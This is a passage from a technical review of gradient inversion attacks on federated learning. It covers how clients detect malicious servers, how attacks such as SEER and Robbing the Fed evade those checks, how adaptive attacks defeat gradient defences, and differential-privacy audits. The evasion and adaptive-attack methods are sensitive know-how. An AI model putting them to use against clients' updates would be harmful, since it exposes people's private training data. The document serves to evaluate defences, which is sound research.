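There is evidence that clients could detect the older attacks. Robbing the Fed adds a conspicuous layer to the model. Some related attacks instead set the convolutional filters to pass the image through unchanged, which in a ResNet-18 means altering about 98% of the weights by hand.

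Garov and colleagues also built a check for attacks like Fishing that isolate one image. For each layer, the client compares the length of the largest single-example gradient with the total length of the others:

D-SNR = largest length / sum of the other lengths

The ratio divides the length of the largest gradient in a batch by the sum of the other gradients' lengths, and the client uses the highest value over all layers. If four gradients have lengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9 / 3 = 3. If all four have the same length, it is 1/3. Fishing makes the ratio infinite, because the other images' gradients vanish. When Garov and colleagues weakened the attack until the ratio looked normal, the attack stopped working. The ratio is sometimes high for an honest model that has overfitted, and the client should skip that round too, because its data are still exposed.

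SEER passes this check because it separates the images only inside the secret decoder. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that such attacks cannot work in realistic systems. They note that most newer networks have replaced batch normalisation, and that a client's own training overwrites the server's changes after a few steps. The first point is weaker, since Hatamizadeh and colleagues treated batch normalisation as normal practice for hospitals. Neither point applies to a client that uses batch normalisation and sends a single gradient.

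Wang and Li also found that the D-SNR check misses Robbing the Fed. When they ran that attack on a ResNet-18, the ratio stayed near zero because the attack separates many images at once and no single one dominates. They propose a broader test in which the client takes five trial steps on 128 of its own examples and looks for sudden changes in the statistics of the most vulnerable layers. The scores for such changes stayed below 4,000 throughout training in an ordinary ResNet-18, but under Fishing the score for the last layer's biases was nearly 100 billion.

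The test took less than a second, but it ran on a computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a phone. The main text gives detection scores only for Fishing, which the simpler check already catches. It gives none for SEER, the attack that most needs a new detector. A subtle attack could also be hard to distinguish because ordinary scores range from almost zero to nearly 4,000.

All these results concern what a client could detect if it looked. Wang and Li argue that standard software would reject an extra layer even if the client didn't look, because the layer would not match the client's own copy of the model. This protects a hospital that installed the model itself, but a phone gets its training software from the company that runs the server. The suspected attacker would then also have to write the code that does this check. Garov and colleagues add that the older attacks remain a real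 threat as "zero-day exploits", meaning that they would work until clients knew what to look for.

### Attacks on live systems

Du, Guo, Fan and their colleagues, and the Toronto group, all got their results from simulations they ran themselves. It is harder to establish whether anyone has used gradient inversion against a live system, and a lack of public reports would prove little. An honest-but-curious server can run the attack months later on its own copy of an update without sending the client anything unusual, so the client would not notice. The operator would have no reason to publish the result.

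Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular operator has tried such an attack, and a 5% chance that the public would hear about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the 20% only to about 19%. A lack of reports would be better evidence about malicious servers, because they send tampered models to clients, who could detect them, but only if clients keep and examine the models they receive.

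Attacks may also be rare for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. A company that makes a keyboard could directly record what people type, which would be much easier than reconstructing it from gradients. This option would lower the risk from gradient inversion without making the updates any safer. But an intruder who steals a server's files may have only the updates to work with.

### The case for worst-case tests

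Garov and colleagues argue that tests with an honest-but-curious server understate the risk, because a real server can be malicious or an attacker can take it over. The risk can also grow over time, because a client cannot take back an update, and a server that stores it can attack it years later with better methods. FedLeak, for example, worked in settings where earlier attacks had failed, so a client that relied on those failures would have been wrong to think the updates it had already sent were safe.

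Worst-case tests also suit the guarantees that systems make. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that in a logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient for one example is that example's features multiplied by a number. Sharing the gradient can therefore leak information about them even if the data stays on the device, so the paper uses differential privacy for protection. That guarantee has to hold against any attacker, so an evaluator checking a system's stated ε has to try the strongest attack available. A weak attack could fail even if the system added no noise.

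Researchers who doubt the practical threat also use worst-case tests to compare defences. Wang, Hugh and Li tested their own defence, which adds noise to selected parts of the gradient, on a single client in the first round of training, with the wide initial weights they had criticised. They call this setting completely unrealistic and use it to exaggerate the differences between defences. Under realistic settings, the attacks would have failed against every defence, so the test would have shown no difference between them.

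A worst-case score helps an operator judge what clients could lose if a protection fails. For example, if a faulty software update turned off secure aggregation, the server would receive each phone's update separately, and the tests on single clients would become the relevant ones. The score doesn't estimate how often clients lose data in practice, because that also depends on how often the worst case occurs.

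## How can a benchmark understate the risk?

An attack that recovers a client's photograph proves that the update revealed it, but a failed attack proves much less because another attack might succeed on the same update. The best result in a benchmark is therefore a lower bound on what the update leaks, and the actual leakage can be much greater. Some of the failures described earlier came from an inadequate search, for example when an attack ran for 50 steps instead of thousands. FedLeak later recovered images from large batches on which older attacks had failed. Valadi and colleagues call reconstruction improbable for modern image models, but they appropriately limit this conclusion to optimisation attacks from an honest-but-curious server.

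Comparisons of defences are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose a client doubles every entry of its gradient before sending it. An attack that tries to match the doubled gradient exactly will search for the wrong image, and a benchmark might record this as a successful defence. But an attacker who knows about the doubling can halve the entries to recover the original gradient. To find out whether a defence removes information or only disrupts a particular attack, a benchmark needs an adaptive attack, which is redesigned with knowledge of the defence.

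### Four ways to process an update

Du and colleagues, who favour the 2-bit rounding described earlier, tested four common ways of processing a gradient: rounding its entries (quantisation), keeping only the largest ones (sparsification), clipping, and adding Gaussian noise. For each method, they report the setting that best balances privacy and accuracy on ResNet-18 and on Swin, a vision transformer. They conclude that even trivial processing stops the most powerful attacks.

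This contradicts Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), who argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* that quantisation and sparsification should not count as defences. Their attack, ROG, reduces the number of unknowns by searching for a small version of the image. Shrinking a 224 × 224 photograph to 56 × 56, for instance, cuts the unknowns from 150,528 to 9,408. ROG enlarges the guess, computes its gradient and compares that with the client's processed gradient. After the search, another network cleans up the image. ROG is a stronger general attack rather than one redesigned for each defence.

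Du and colleagues included ROG in their tests. The table gives its LPIPS, where lower means a better reconstruction.

| Network and data | Quantisation | Sparsification | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.190 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.186 |

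ROG failed in 13 of the 16 cases by Du and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1. But that cut-off is untested, and the score for quantisation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was 0.117, only just on the safe side.

They explain the disagreement by saying that Yue and colleagues did not test the defences thoroughly in a practical federated system. In their own test, however, the attacked client trained once on a single batch of ten images, so the server received one gradient. They chose this setup to help the attacks, but it means that extra local training cannot explain why ROG did badly. Image size might explain it, because Yue and colleagues designed ROG for high-resolution photographs, and a CIFAR image is only 32 × 32 pixels before any shrinking.

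Du and colleagues also do not report adapting the attacks to each defence. The attacks, as run, mostly fail on processed gradients of small images, but those gradients may still reveal the images.

### Training an attack on defended gradients

Learning to Invert, the attack by Wu and colleagues, adapts to a defence almost automatically because the server can apply the clients' defence to the gradients it uses to train its network. The table shows the mean squared error (MSE) for single CIFAR-10 images and LeNet. Wu and colleagues also slightly adapted the two older attacks to each defence.

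| Defence | Inverting Gradients | Jeon and colleagues' generator attack | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sending only the sign of each entry | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Dropping 99% of entries | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

The generator attack is the best of the three without a defence. An evaluator who chose it for that reason and then added noise would measure an error of 0.124, which is a PSNR of about 9 dB, and conclude that the noise was effective. But Learning to Invert reaches about 19 dB on the same defended gradients, above the 18 dB threshold that Du and colleagues use to count an image as leaked.

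Some of this advantage comes from the scoring. An attacker who ignored the gradient and always submitted the average CIFAR-10 image would have an error of about 0.06, and the older attacks often did worse than that. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to avoid such bad guesses. Its errors in the table are still well below 0.06, but they rose to between 0.035 and 0.039 with batches of four and a larger network.

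The attack needs auxiliary data similar to the client's. It did almost as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000, but very badly when all its images came from classes the client did not have. Adding only 250 images from the client's classes reduced the error under sign compression to 0.02 or less. A hospital that runs the server for other hospitals could easily have 250 similar scans.

On text, one defence even helped an attacker. When clients trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, the TAG attack recovered 74% of the tokens from the full gradient and 100% when clients sent only its signs. Wu and colleagues think the signs happened to be a better target for the attack's search to match. On a BERT classifier, however, sending only signs reduced TAG's ROUGE-1 from 51 to 9, while Learning to Invert reached 70. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a defence weakens every attack.

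Wu and colleagues' results refute the claim that compression is a defence in itself. However, they tested only single sentences and batches of at most four images, so their results do not show that an attacker could recover large batches from compressed updates.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

*SVDefense* (2025) tested five defences on handwritten digits, assuming that the server knows how each one works. The defences were CENSOR, PRECODE, Soteria, plain pruning and Dual Gradient Pruning (DGP), which drops both the largest and the smallest gradient entries. Existing attacks with practical changes got past all five.

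An attacker can adapt to a random defence by simulating the client's random choices many times and matching the average result, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. This does not help against simple added noise, because averaging many noisy copies of a dummy gradient only recovers the noiseless dummy gradient, which the attacker already had. Against some defences, the attacker needs no special technique. For example, randomly changing a client's learning rate alters the length of its update but not its direction, and the Inverting Gradients attack ignores length.

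*SVDefense* concludes that a defence should change every entry of the gradient irreversibly. Its method splits each layer's gradient into components, whose strengths are called singular values, and discards the weakest. If the singular values are 6, 3 and 2, their squares are 36, 9 and 4. Keeping the first two components preserves 45/49, or 92%, of the total, so a client with a 90% threshold would discard the third. Clients with more uneven classes get a lower threshold because they were easier to attack in a preliminary test. A benchmark that gives every client the same mix of classes would miss that extra risk.

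GGL and GRAB, described earlier, also exploit knowledge of what the client does to its gradient. *ARES* (2026) shows that the evaluator has to adapt the scoring to the defence as well. Some clients crop or otherwise transform their images as a defence. ARES recovered the transformed images from batches of 32 with an average PSNR of 86.8 dB, which is practically exact. Scoring them against the untransformed originals could have made the attack look like a failure.

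### Defences proposed in 2026

Many new defences are still tested only against old attacks. *TIP* (Wang and Su, 2026) adds noise to the parts of a network that matter most for classification. Wang and Su tested it against two existing attacks on ten images per dataset, one image at a time, and the stronger attack's PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 20.4 to 11.2 dB. But TIP adds noise to only 10% of the channels in each convolutional layer, so an adaptive attacker could try to ignore those channels and match the gradients of the rest. Du and colleagues found that matching only 2.27% of GoogLeNet's gradient worked better than matching all of it, so this adaptive attack would be worth testing.

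Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose HyperFL++ in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Each client uses a second network to generate most of its model's weights from a private list of 128 numbers. It shares only that second network and keeps its model's final layer private. They attacked 50 images per dataset with Inverting Gradients, a method from 2020, and the PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell from 16.2 to 8.3 dB. They argue that an attack redesigned for HyperFL++ is infeasible because the server would have to work out the private parts and the images together. They may be right, but other attackers have worked out hidden labels and dropout patterns along with the data, so the argument needs an experiment.

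*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026) uses a better set of attacks. It compares a new defence, NODE, with six earlier ones using five published attacks, but its main experiments include no attack redesigned for NODE. The table shows part of the results on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction quality is measured in SSIM, so lower values mean better protection.

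| Defence | Model accuracy | Inverting Gradients | CI-Net | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Dropping 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| DGP | 89.5% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Clipping and noise (σ = 0.004) | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| NODE (cosine 0.2) | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If the evaluator had used only Inverting Gradients, dropping 90% of entries would look like an excellent defence, yet CI-Net recovers the images almost as if there were no defence. This test favours CI-Net because the networks use the sigmoid, but a defence should not depend on the attacker choosing the wrong method. The average over the five attacks is also misleading, because a real attacker can run all five and use the best result. It ranks DGP above Soteria, although the best attack scores 0.81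 against DGP and 0.41 against Soteria.

NODE adds random noise at right angles to the true gradient, scaled so that the cosine similarity between the true and the sent gradient is always a chosen value, such as 0.2. The noise is then almost five times as long as the gradient, which sounds like strong protection. But ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.0003. For a candidate image chosen in advance,

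similarity to the sent gradient ≈ 0.2 × similarity to the true gradient

with an error of only about 0.0003. Suppose a client trained on one photograph. A server that has the right photograph would measure a similarity of 0.200, while an image whose gradient has a similarity of 0.9 to the true one would give 0.180. The gap is more than 60 times the error. The server could therefore confirm that the client used a particular photograph, even if every reconstruction failed.

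The same calculation suggests redesigning the reconstruction attack by rescaling its smoothness penalty, as an adaptive attacker would. NODE makes the gradient-matching term of the objective about five times weaker, so an unmodified penalty may dominate the search. Rescaling might not be enough, because a search over many pixels can also fit some of the noise, but it is an obvious test to run.

### A limit on every attack

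Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Capano and colleagues note that an attacker cannot weaken the guarantee by processing the output further. The limit on membership inference follows from the definition of DP. Let S be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability of an output in S is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Hence

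TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the answer "not a member" gives another limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

Both limits hold, so the smaller one counts. The table ignores δ, which is usually tiny.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With ε = 1, the best possible attacker finds fewer than three members in a hundred while wrongly accusing one non-member in a hundred. With ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to find practically all members at the same false positive rate. If a benchmark reports a TPR of 1% at ε = 10, the guarantee doesn't explain why it is so low. The formal analysis may be too pessimistic, since it usually assumes an attacker who sees every noisy step, or the attack may be weak. The result doesn't show which. In the NIST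 exercise at ε = 200, one attack found none of the members at 1% FPR, but another found 4 of 13.

A DP guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. If ε = 1 covers one record and a patient has ten records, the guarantee for the patient is only about ε = 10. Who adds the noise matters too. If a trusted server adds it after combining the updates, the guarantee protects against people who see the resulting model, but not against the server, which still sees what it received. Clients can add their own noise instead, but this reduces accuracy. Capano and colleagues illustrate the loss with a count of people, where the error stays constant when a trusted party adds the noise but grows with the square root of the number of people when each person adds their own. For a million people, the error is in the thousands rather than the single digits, depending on ε.

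Adding noise does not by itself provide DP, even when a paper quotes an ε. The NODE paper claims the same guarantee as ordinary DP training, under an assumption about the size of each record's gradient. But with a cosine similarity of 0.2, the sent gradient is exactly five times as long as the true one. If a client's gradient has length 1.0 with a patient's record and 1.1 without it, the server receives a gradient of length 5.0 or 5.5. The two cases never produce the same output, so no finite ε is valid unless δ is 1, which gives no privacy guarantee. TIP has a similar problem, since 90% of the channels carry no noise. Wang and Su also set ε at 5 for each client in every round. In their simulation, a client takes part in about 100 of the 1,000 rounds, and simply adding up ε over those rounds would give 500.

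### Planting records to test a guarantee

A privacy audit turns an attack into a measurement of ε. The evaluator plants known records, often unusual ones that a model will memorise easily, in some training runs and leaves them out of others. A membership attack then guesses which runs included them. Rearranging the first DP limit gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 tests with the planted record and 1,000 without. The attack flags 200 of the first group and 10 of the second, so the TPR is 20%, the FPR is 1%, and ε appears to be at least ln 20, or 3.0. To allow for chance, the evaluator uses the lower end of the TPR's 95% confidence interval (17.6%) and the upper end of the FPR's (1.8%), which reduces the estimate to about 2.3. If the developers claimed ε = 1, the audit has found a mistake in their proof or code. If they claimed ε = 8, the result is consistent with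 the claim but doesn't confirm it, because a stronger attack could give a higher estimate.

The number of tests limits what an audit can show. Even if the attack made no errors in those 2,000 tests, the evaluator could prove only that ε was at least about 5.6. The soybean test, with 13 members and 103 non-members, could not have shown by this method that ε was above about 3.1. An audit that small provides almost no evidence about whether ε = 200 realistically describes the risk.

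Thousands of complete training runs take a lot of compute, so evaluators may plant many records in one run. This produces results that are not independent, which need a different statistical analysis. Federated learning makes this easier in one respect, because the evaluator can add fake clients that send updates in random directions. As with NODE's noise, random directions in a model with millions of parameters hardly overlap, so the evaluator can look for each one separately. Whether to plant whole clients or single records depends on whether the guarantee being tested covers all the data on a device or only one record.

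An audit can also understate the risk if the auditor sees less than the suspected attacker would. An audit of the final model may miss leakage that a server could detect by observing every training round. Google's audit of its Android text-selection model tested what the model had memorised, so it could not rule out leakage through individual updates.

### Measures that need no attack

Carletti and colleagues distinguish scores for completed attacks from measures that assess a model's vulnerability before any attack. The probe by Valadi and colleagues is close to the second kind, but it depends on the distance that a particular attack minimises. Other measures quantify how the gradient responds to changes in the input.

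Du and colleagues' test, described earlier, measures how much a gradient changes when an image changes slightly. Its score, Input-Gradient Smoothness Analysis (IGSA), is the reciprocal of the average change in the gradient, with more weight on layers near the input. An average change of 0.1 gives a score of 10, and a change of 2 gives 0.5. A high score means a smooth gradient, which should make the search easier. Across nine networks, reconstructions were acceptable while IGSA stayed high and tended to fail once it dropped. Du and colleagues show this in graphs but give no correlation. They also rescaled the scores separately for each network, so they can track one network during training but cannot rank different networks.

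IGSA predicts whether an attacker's search will work, not how much the gradient reveals. Suppose x is a private value, one model's gradient is 2x and another's is 0.01x, and each gradient has noise of 0.1. An attacker can work out x to within 0.05 from the first gradient but only to within 10 from the second. IGSA scores the second model as more vulnerable because its gradient barely changes with x. Du and colleagues compared IGSA with only one attack, which used gradient matching and a smoothness prior. FedLeak later did well on trained versions of two of their nine networks, so a low score late in training may mean only that the older attack fails.

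Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Risk to Resilience*, aim for an upper bound instead. Their Invertibility Loss describes the most that any reconstruction attack could achieve for a given example and model, and they derive a computable limit on it. The limit depends on the Jacobian, a table of how much each number the client sends changes when each input value changes. In the example above, the Jacobians are 2 and 0.01, and the larger one makes x easier to recover. They also turn the limit into a risk estimator, InvRE, which does not depend on a choice of attack, and report supporting experiments on real datasets.

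A measure based on the Jacobian could reveal a risk that weak attacks miss, but its assumptions need as much scrutiny as an attack's. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one input, whereas an attacker may start far from that input and may know what typical data look like.

A theoretical guarantee can depend on the attacker's method, as it does in the NODE paper. The paper proves that if a defence moves the gradient by a distance d, and the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then any input that exactly matches the defended gradient differs from the true one by at least d / L. With d = 5 and L = 100, the difference is at least 0.05. The proof is correct, but it covers only attackers who try to match the defended gradient. The bound also holds for the client who doubles its gradient, yet an attacker can avoid it completely by halving the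 numbers.

Attacks can therefore test these measures too. If an attack recovers an example more accurately than an upper bound allows, the bound or one of its assumptions is wrong. A failed attack doesn't prove that the bound is correct.
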